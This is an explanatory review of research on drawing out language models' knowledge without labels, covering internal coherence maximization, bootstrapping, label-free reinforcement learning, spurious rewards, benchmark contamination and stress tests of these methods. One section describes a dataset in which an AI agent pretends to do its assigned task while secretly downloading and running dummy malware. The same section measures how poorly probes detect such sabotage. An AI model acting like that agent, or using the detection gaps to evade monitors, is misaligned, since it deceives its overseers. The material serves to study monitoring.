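All of these results used training sets of about 2,000 claims, though GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, golden labels outperformed the simple methods. Accuracy with golden labels rose by about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Generating one fixed set of labels prevented this collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. The researchers think that longer training on golden labels teaches the model something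 new, while a small amount only brings out what it already knows. They did not run ICM at this size, so it might do better than the simple methods.

They tried to reproduce ICM on a smaller scale, using the official code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 claims. On author gender, it reached about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to three benchmarks, so groups outside Anthropic can run it.

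Stopping the Alpaca search at its peak would have given a respectable 75%, but the researchers could see the peak only because they had the golden labels. A user without them could notice if every claim had received the same label, but not that a mixed set of labels had become less accurate. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore chose not to report the peak, because nobody can assume that an unsupervised setting has enough labelled examples to find it.

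Computing time is another obstacle. ICM needs only two to four steps per claim, but each step requires computing a probability for every claim labelled so far, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the work. Labelling 256 claims with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end graphics processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes.

### Coherence as a way to prevent overfitting

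Why should agreement among a model's answers make them more accurate? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, answer with a theory that covers ICM, bootstrapping and debates between copies of a model. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that the model would give them all, one after another:

coherence = Σ log₂ p(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

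ICM's mutual predictability is similar but predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones.

Their example asks which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. The model gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both and 17.5% to each of four other combinations: mustard or something else on the burger, with ketchup or something else on the fries. If each question is considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, with a coherence of −1.74 against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

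If those probabilities are correct, though, choosing the most coherent answers gets fewer questions right on average, because it maximises the chance that the whole set is right rather than the number of right answers. Answering mayonnaise to both questions gets an average of 0.6 of the two answers right, while answering mustard and ketchup gets 0.7.

The example also shows a weakness of mutual predictability. Anyone who uses mayonnaise on one dish uses it on the other, so each answer perfectly predicts the other, and the combination gets the highest possible score of 0. It would still get 0 if only 1% of people ate that way, but its coherence would fall to −6.6, because coherence also depends on the probability of the first answer. Answers that predict one another can score well under ICM even if the set as a whole is very unlikely, which may be part of why ICM needs a separate rule against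 identical labels.

The theory connects coherence to regularization, the standard remedy for overfitting. With few labelled examples, many complicated sets of answers will fit them by luck, so a learner should prefer simple ones. Without its minus sign, coherence is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model's predictions. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for length from the accuracy on N labelled examples:

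accuracy on labelled examples − √[(2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. They prove that the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy comes from the code based on the closest available approximation to the process that produced the true answers. They argue that for language tasks, this approximation is a pretrained model.

The formula needs labelled examples. As their number, N, approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit and the formula no longer guarantees anything. ICM uses no labelled examples, but Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model has already learned from them, since its training text contains an enormous number of questions with their answers. They therefore call the search for coherent answers unsupervised, but the full pipeline, including pretraining, semi-supervised.

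The paper acknowledges that its argument that a pretrained model can stand in for explicit labels is a conjecture, supported by a heuristic derivation. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and the paper reports no experiments comparing coherence with other kinds of regularization.

Qiu and colleagues' own test on GSM8K had the same problem as the attempt to reproduce ICM. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly answered each question with its current answers to other questions in the prompt. Across 100 runs in the best setting, accuracy rose from 25% to an average peak of 46%, then fell to 36% by the fortieth round. They recommend stopping early, "assuming the ability to evaluate desired properties", which requires labels when the desired property is accuracy.

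They also reply to the objection that a set of answers can be coherent but false, like a conspiracy theory. They think pretraining text makes most such sets improbable, because they conflict with much else the model has learned, though whether this is enough to single out the truth remains open. This protection is weakest where the text itself is wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such methods to elicit superhuman knowledge even from very powerful base models, because a false belief that many people hold consistently can be as easy to predict as the truth.

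## Reinforcement learning without answer keys

Internal coherence maximization turns agreement among a model's answers into labels and then fine-tunes the model on them. Reinforcement learning can use agreement as a reward directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with an answer key, and training makes the solutions with right answers more likely. Unsupervised RLVR takes the reward from the model's own outputs instead of an answer key. On some models, this works nearly as well as using the key. On one of those models, rewards assigned by coin toss also worked, so that model's gains are hard to interpret.

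### Agreement and confidence as rewards

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, rewards agreement. The model writes N solutions to a problem x, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The reward for a solution y is

r(x, y) = 1 if y ends in the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise

Other methods reward confidence. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from U, the distribution in which all tokens are equally likely:

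r(x, y) = (1/T) Σ D(U ‖ πₜ), with D(U ‖ π) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log π(v)

Here T is the number of tokens in the solution, πₜ is the model's probability distribution over tokens at position t, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Entropy rewards similarly use −(1/T) Σ H(πₜ), where the entropy H is large when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, if each has a probability of 25%, self-certainty is 0 and the entropy reward is −1.39, the lowest possible value for each. If one token has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, self-certainty rises to 2.08 and the entropy reward to −0.17, whether or not the likely token is right.

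### One question and eight samples

Most of these studies train with an algorithm called GRPO, which calculates an advantage for each solution by taking its reward and subtracting the average reward of a group of solutions. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, but six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 46. Someone who counts those six twice gets 52. The table shows two invented groups of eight solutions.

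| Group | Answer | Solutions | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right majority | 46 | 5 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Right majority | 52 | 2 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Right majority | 47 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Wrong majority | 52 | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Wrong majority | 46 | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| Wrong majority | 47 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

Majority voting gives the same training signal as the answer key when the majority answer is right, but when it is wrong, voting rewards the common mistake and penalises both correct solutions. A confidence reward depends on how certain the model was while writing each solution, so it could favour any of the eight.

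### Why these rewards sharpen what is already there

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that all such rewards sharpen the model's starting distribution, meaning that they make its likely answers likelier still. Their analysis uses a common training objective that also penalises the model for moving away from where it was, with a strength β. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the best possible result of one round is

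p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 62.5%, like those in the table, rises to 82%, then 92%, then 97%. These percentages are the same whether that answer is 46 or 52. A real training step produces only part of this increase, but He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability.

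The proof covers majority voting on a single problem. For most of the confidence rewards, the paper gives a proof sketch, and it says that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. The paper also reports training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy reward. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

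Training on one problem can still change the answers to others. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the most rewarded solution was mostly wrong, its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. They also ran TTRL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Afterwards, single attempts were right 68.1% of the time, while the majority answer among 1,024 attempts by the original model had been right on 50.8% of the problems. If training had only taught the model to give its original majority answer every time, its accuracy could not have passed 50.8%. He and colleagues count this as a real improvement in ability, though there is evidence, described below, that the model had already seen some of those problems.

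### Accuracy rises and then falls

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with majority voting on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it matched or beat the same model trained with the answer key. Later, its solutions continued to agree more with one another while its accuracy fell. Accuracy also declined with the four confidence rewards they tested. Rewarding the probability of a whole solution produced very short solutions, because every extra token lowers that probability, and entropy rewards produced repetitive text. Accuracy declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

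Both the starting model and engineering choices had a large effect on when training collapsed, although the paper attributes the timing to the starting model "rather than engineering choices". With majority voting, the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model that had also had supervised fine-tuning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into single-problem updates brought on collapse within 20 steps. The most stable settings delayed it to about step 1,000, but no combination prevented it on the full dataset.

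To find those settings, the researchers varied four hyperparameters for each reward and compared accuracy on the test benchmarks and how often the pseudo-labels matched the answer key. Both comparisons require the correct answers, but this doesn't weaken their conclusion, since well-chosen settings make collapse harder to demonstrate. The study shows whole training curves, so the method's results don't depend on hand-picking the best checkpoint. The reward can't be used to decide when to stop training, because it keeps rising after accuracy has peaked.

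He and colleagues also propose using a short run to the point of collapse to help developers choose a starting model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Finding this point, which they call the Model Collapse Step, uses 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They describe the measure as needing no ground-truth labels, but they define it as the step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match the answer key, so the measure as defined still needs the labels.

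Small datasets are an exception to the collapse. Training stayed stable over 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but not with 512 or more. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and another competition improved even when the researchers picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. They suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing much else. Consistent with this, its overall behaviour changed only about half as much as with 512 problems. GRPO may also help keep training stable, because once all eight solutions to a problem agree, every advantage is zero and the problem stops affecting the model.

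The exception is useful to someone who wants to adapt a model to one short test. But agreement reached its maximum both in the stable run with 32 problems and in runs that collapsed, so a user can't tell from full agreement whether a run has collapsed.

### Coin tosses as rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with progressively worse rewards in place of the answer key. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

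| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer among 64 earlier samples | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin toss is as likely for a wrong solution as for a right one, so it contains no information about the answers. Training Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models with rewards unrelated to correctness mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

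The coin-toss result makes the majority-vote result weaker evidence. Majority voting achieved 93% of the gain from correct answers relative to the untrained model, but only about three quarters of it (5.7 of 7.7 points) relative to the coin toss. On 500 problems, a difference of two or three points could be chance. Researchers have offered three explanations for the coin-toss result.

### Clipping and the habit of writing code

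The first explanation is clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. The program divides each token's new probability by its old one, and if the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, it stops encouraging the ratio to move further out. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel on average, except where clipping removes one of them. The remaining push moves the ratio back towards the range.

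*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, whose upper limit would be 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit ever applies and the remaining push is always upwards. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and can be pushed back from either side. Random rewards therefore tend to make a model's most common choices even more common.

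Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, even though it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose as high as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues tested whether writing code caused the gain in accuracy. Making the original model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, while the same sentence lowered the Llama 3.1 8B chat model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding solutions for using the requested format also improved accuracy, but that gain disappeared when solutions containing Python earned no reward.

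Random rewards did not reproduce the rise over 650 steps when clipping was switched off, although individual runs went up or down by chance. This supports clipping as the mechanism. Code can't be the full explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 when the reward excluded Python. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, while the revised abstract of February 2026 gives clipping as the explanation.

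### Benchmark problems seen in training

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the continuation matched the rest exactly. The table shows the percentage of problems for which it did.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
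| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. A related Qwen model, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question word for word and solved it. This is hard to explain unless the problems were in the training text. The pattern across benchmarks also fits, because the two benchmarks with no exact matches are the newest. Shao and colleagues' own results support the same explanation. On AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the answer key changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

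Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps as a test that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

The completion test is strong evidence of contamination, but the arithmetic test is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains. Long calculations with many decimal places differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new, and the researchers had to replace the all-or-nothing reward with one that gave credit for close answers. Contamination also doesn't explain how random rewards could bring out a memorised answer. Wu and colleagues also attribute that to clipping, so the two explanations are compatible, and the disagreement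 is mostly over whether clipping amplifies a way of reasoning or a stored solution. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes the second view, hypothesising that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieval.

### Model strength and a low starting score

The third explanation is that a strong enough model improves under almost any reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, summarises the case for it, which is that clipping bias is too small to provide a training signal and that gains also appear in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that its training problems were not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't answer Wu and colleagues, whose evidence concerns the *test* problems.

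Wu and colleagues reply that a strong model should also improve on clean problems, and Qwen did not. But Qwen's accuracy fell as the calculations got longer, so it may not be strong at ten-step arithmetic.

Some of the 21.4 points may come from a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that removing the official chat format from the prompt also helped the untrained model a great deal, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to this better baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of improved reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few examples, which requires no training. Random labels in a prompt had a similar effect in the experiments on internal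 coherence maximization.

*Probe with Participation Trophies*, an October 2026 study, removed the problems as well as the answers by training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens followed an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The study concludes that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

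*Checking the Checkers* calls the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Under all three explanations, though, the gain comes from what the model learned before training with random rewards began.

### Where people and answer keys came in

Much of the supervision came from the starting model's training data. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on a trillion more tokens of mathematical text than the general Qwen2.5 models, and the completion test suggests that this text, or the general text it trained on earlier, included benchmark problems. Wu and colleagues think the training data also included detailed solutions, because the answers that looked memorised came with coherent reasoning and valid code.

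People also chose the problems. Majority voting needs questions with one short answer that a program can extract and compare, so it doesn't suit essays or open-ended advice. Choosing such questions requires no labels, but filtering them by difficulty can. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt every problem 16 times and kept only those it solved between 1 and 15 times. This filter requires an answer key and removes the problems the model never solved, for which the majority answer is almost certainly wrong. TTRL has a different advantage because it trains on the test questions, though not on their answers. This favours it in comparisons with models trained on other questions, even if those models had an answer key.

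The format rule, which requires the model to put its final answer in a box using a mark-up command, is a task specification that anyone could write. A model that can already solve the problems can raise its score just by following this rule, and that can be a large part of the early gain. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) describes a run in which a program could extract an answer from 67% of a base model's solutions at the first step and 84% by the eighth.

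### Collapse on other models and subjects

Most of the encouraging results come from Qwen models and mathematics. In April 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested majority voting and self-certainty on Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using 1,024 training problems. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model, on mathematics and science. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, as its solutions converged on a single output.

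Researchers got majority voting to work on a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters only after training it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 written-out solutions, which they had filtered to keep only those with correct final answers. Majority voting then brought large gains, but it failed when they used the same 43,500 problems without the reasoning. The reward still needed no labels, but it worked because the researchers had used verified answers one stage earlier.

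Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model's written reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning starts. Llama models reached high training rewards sooner than Qwen models, often with reasoning that did not support their answers. A language model judged the reasoning, with only a small check by people, so this explanation is less certain than the collapses themselves.

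### How wrong votes can cancel out

Six months later, Wilson and colleagues reported that training on majority votes can push a model in almost the same direction as training on the answer key, even when many of the votes are wrong. This seems to contradict the sharpening argument, which covers one problem at a time. Training, however, adds up the updates from a whole batch and applies the sum to weights that all problems share. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote hardly affects even its own problem. The effect of many wrong votes depends on whether their errors push the weights in the same direction.

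If B errors have a typical size s, and ρ is the average alignment between pairs of them, their sum has length

s·√(B·(1 + (B − 1)·ρ))

A hundred errors add up to ten times the size of one error if their directions are unrelated (ρ = 0), and to a hundred times if they all point the same way (ρ = 1). The useful parts of the updates share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh unrelated errors.

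Wilson and colleagues calculated the majority-vote update and the answer-key update from the same solutions for five Qwen and Llama models. They compared the updates' directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on every model. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, and the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

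They also corrupted the answer key. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same share by a common rule, targeting the longest right solutions and the shortest wrong ones, lowered the cosine to 0.29. Self-certainty has a milder form of this problem because it favours confident-sounding solutions to every question. Even after a correction for length, its cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models, which fits its poor results in Rahman and colleagues' tests.

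The April and October results mostly concern different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, Qwen3-4B, for 26 steps, while the collapses often came after hundreds. Across nine of those 26 steps, errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Training with the answer key also produced better results than training with votes. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key. Single-answer accuracy rose by much closer amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the key, so voting mainly taught the model to give on the first attempt the answer it would have given most often anyway. He and colleagues' argument largely predicts this, although the majority answer also became slightly more accurate.

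The two accounts conflict over small datasets. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when a model revisits the same problems until errors accumulate. But the model that He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for about 600 passes did not collapse, even though the majority answer was wrong for nearly all the problems. Nobody has yet measured whether the errors in that run shared a direction.

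Wilson and colleagues also expect failure where many problems lead to the same mistake, as can happen with widely held misconceptions. A user without an answer key can see how often a model's solutions disagree, but Wilson and colleagues needed the answer key to find out whether its mistakes share a direction.

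## What happens when the helpful conditions are removed

Bootstrapping and internal coherence maximization did well on balanced data with clear right answers and no feature more salient than truth. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these three conditions and ran a range of unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on them.

### What each method could see

The experiments simulate a developer who has a base model, unlabelled examples of a hard task, and labelled examples of a much easier task. During training, the developer doesn't know which distracting features the data contain, how many of the answers are right, or whether every question has a right answer.

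| Method | Uses unlabelled hard examples | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | No | None |
| Random few-shot prompting | Yes | Random ones |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Yes | The model's own |
| CCS and PCA probes | Yes | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | No | Right answers on the easy task |
| Golden few-shot prompting and supervised probe (ceilings) | Yes | Right answers on the hard task |

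The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. The model never reasoned in writing. The prompting methods compared the probabilities of two answer words, such as "True" and "False". Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of internal coherence maximization and did not test fine-tuning. They mostly used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and also used the 70-billion-parameter version for some tests.

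### Features that stand out more than truth

In the first challenge, the model had to say which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was more correct. The researchers made one solution, chosen at random, stand out. In the sycophancy version, which they also used to test cluster normalisation, a professor in the prompt agreed with that solution. In the other versions, the solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops, or was in the past or future tense.

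The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their ordinary accuracy when punctuation was altered, and within 2 when tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Alice's opinion had a similar effect on CCS, but it also caused problems for prompting and for a probe trained on labels. For the prompting methods, the effect may also reflect a reasonable inference. A professor's answer is usually right in ordinary text, so a model that can't check the arithmetic has some reason to trust it, but no such reason to rely on tense.

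The results on two datasets of real comments are harder to explain this way. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an uncorrelated label for political stance. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed better with the stance labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still agreed better with the stance labels. A model of this size may not know whether many of the statements are correct, which would explain low accuracy on the factual labels but not the better agreement with the stance labels.

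Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as well as, or better than, explicitness.

In these tests only the prompt told an unsupervised method which feature to look for, and a clear and accurate task specification wasn't enough.

### Training on safe examples only

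The second challenge concerns the balance of answers. Each example in the Ctrl-Z dataset is a sequence of ten commands that an AI agent, GPT-4o mini, ran on a computer. The agent either did its assigned task honestly or pretended to while downloading and running a dummy malware file. After filtering, Canavan and colleagues had 3,438 sequences, about two-thirds of them safe. They made training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe and measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

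With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model, even though its only training labels were about the sizes of numbers. It isn't trained on the command sequences, so their balance can't affect it. On the smaller model it reached 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS reached there with balanced data.

Even an AUROC of 0.87 is modest for catching rare attacks. Suppose the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of the same width, and a developer accepts false alarms on 1% of safe sequences. A detector with an AUROC of 0.87 would then catch about 23% of attacks, and one with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 9%.

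Imbalance is only one cause of the poor results. Unsupervised methods also did badly on balanced Ctrl-Z data, and Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as answer length. Length varied between examples but didn't show which ones were malicious, because safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths overall. The prompt may also have lowered scores, because it used a chat format, which base models aren't trained to follow.

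In other respects the test was easier than the real problem. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method could have improved its score by recognising that model's style. The prompt also included a warning that a system administrator "might be trying to download a malicious script from the internet" and a list of warning signs, such as encoded text and commands irrelevant to the task. A method trained on the set with no malicious sequences therefore had no known examples of the attack, but it still had a description written for this kind of attack. A developer with neither would probably do worse.

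On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the data were balanced, as expected from the argument about subtracting means. When every solution was incorrect, they did as well as with balanced data or better, even though subtracting means should remove the truth signal in that case too.

Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and offer no explanation. One possibility is that the balance that matters is the balance of what the model believes. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct solutions and, because it can't check them properly, 40% of incorrect ones (invented numbers). Putting the share of accepted solutions into the earlier formula, 16p(1 − p), gives the variance along the model's own sense of truth:

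| Training set | Share the model accepts | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 1.44 |
| Half correct | 65% | 3.64 |
| All incorrect | 40% | 3.84 |

This reproduces the pattern, but nobody has tested whether it is the cause. If it is, a developer can't predict how harmful an imbalance will be from the share of right answers alone, and is unlikely to know that share anyway.

### Questions without a right answer

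The third challenge mixed GSM8K solutions with political value statements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Canavan and colleagues used a language model to make sure these claims had no objective answer. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political statements.

They measured this with *relative confidence*, the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from differences among the mathematics scores. If G stands for the mathematics scores, P for the political ones and μ for an average, then

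relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The result is 100% if the political scores all equal the mathematics average, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the political and mathematics scores have the same average, a result below 60% means that the spread of the political scores is more than four-fifths that of the mathematics scores. A user would therefore see similarly confident verdicts on mathematics solutions and on political questions such as gun rights.

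A low score can also mean that the averages are far apart, as they were for CCS. It had learned to separate mathematics from politics, which is a real and very salient difference but not the intended one. Bootstrapped prompting had the other problem. It ranked the mathematics well, but Canavan and colleagues found that it ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. A slight initial leaning toward those answers could have grown into a rule over the rounds.

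The researchers concede that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic, and that the large difference between the two made it easier for methods to sort by source. A set of research questions, some answerable and some not, might be harder to separate by topic.

### Ensembles and a few easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, ensembling, combines many probes in the hope that at least one tracks truth. They added 128 or 256 random directions or principal components one at a time, giving each new probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This takes no labels, but it rewards agreement among the probes, and if a distracting feature influences most of them, they will agree about that feature.

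The second remedy combines unsupervised and easy-to-hard training. In one version, a probe simultaneously minimises the CCS loss on the hard examples and a supervised loss on the easy, labelled number statements. Another version keeps the ensemble of probes trained on the hard examples but weights each probe by its AUROC on the number statements.

Many poor probes can outweigh a good one, even with this weighting. The formula makes a probe with an easy-task AUROC of 0.9 count about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. But if one of 128 probes is at 0.9 and the rest are at 0.5, the good one gets only 30% of the total weight. A probe that scores false statements above true ones gets almost no weight, because the formula never reverses a probe's scores.

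The clearest success was on LIAR, where ensembles of principal components were the only methods that didn't favour political stance over factual correctness, but the ensembles didn't avoid the competing feature in Civil Comments. On the unbalanced command sequences, neither remedy scored above 0.75, so with the larger model the plain easy-to-hard probe beat every combination that added unlabelled data to it. Neither remedy raised relative confidence above 60%. A developer without labels also couldn't tell that a task was like LIAR and needed an ensemble.

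Combining the two approaches explicitly reintroduces labels. Canavan and colleagues compare it to semi-supervised learning, except that the labelled and unlabelled data differ in difficulty. This seems a reasonable trade, because people can say which of two numbers is larger no matter how hard the real task is. But the method can no longer be called label-free, and the gains were too inconsistent to show that these labels are enough.

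### Labels that stayed in the test

The test itself used labels that a developer with a hard task would not have. The researchers read the activations from the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K, and for the fully unsupervised probes they chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC. Both choices depend on knowing the correct answers, so the methods might have done even worse without this help.

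The choice of layer could bias the result in either direction. Choosing the best layer for unmodified GSM8K raises the CCS score on ordinary problems, which is the baseline for the drop, and this alone could make the drop look slightly too large. But it also gives every probe a layer where truth is known to be easy to find, and a user who picked a poor layer would get lower scores on both the ordinary and the altered problems. The choice is easier to defend for the command sequences, because anyone can tune a probe on school mathematics, where the answers are available, and then use it on something harder.

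The sign is a clearer case, because choosing it afterwards hides reversals, as in the CCS transfer results. Suppose a user fixes the sign on ordinary data, where the probe has an AUROC of 0.85, and a distracting feature then lowers the AUROC to 0.35. If the sign were chosen again on the new data, the published AUROC would be 0.65. That would be a drop of only 0.20, while the user's AUROC would have dropped by 0.50.

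The true drop for the unsupervised probes is therefore probably larger than the reported one, by an amount that depends on how often they reversed. The choice of sign also affects comparisons between methods. The easy-to-hard probe gets its sign from the number statements, so a user could have obtained its score of 0.87, whereas the CCS scores include some help from the answer key.

Real data could also lack all three helpful conditions at once. Canavan and colleagues mention that a developer might repair an imbalance by roughly labelling the data with a weak classifier and resampling, but a salient distraction could mislead that classifier too. However, the models tested were small and had to answer without reasoning, and a more capable model might find truth more easily.

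### How far easy examples carry

The 0.87 makes easy-to-hard generalization look promising, and earlier researchers were very optimistic about it. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy questions, such as high-school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. As in the bootstrapping experiments, they measured the share of the gap closed, here with labels for the hard questions as the ceiling. Across four datasets, easy labels usually closed between 70% and 100% of the gap on the hard questions. Training on easy examples sometimes worked better than training on hard ones, because people can label more easy examples and make fewer mistakes. The researchers hypothesize that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question.

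It is less clear how much of this comes from the easy *answers*. Shrivastava and colleagues closed more than half of a similar gap with random labels. Their tasks and models were mostly different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, studies of easy-to-hard generalization should include a random-label baseline, as Canavan and colleagues did.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They estimated how hard each question is from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

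P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. They divided each of six datasets into ten bins by difficulty, trained a model on one bin and tested it on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bins. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby bins, but their performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the range. When training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

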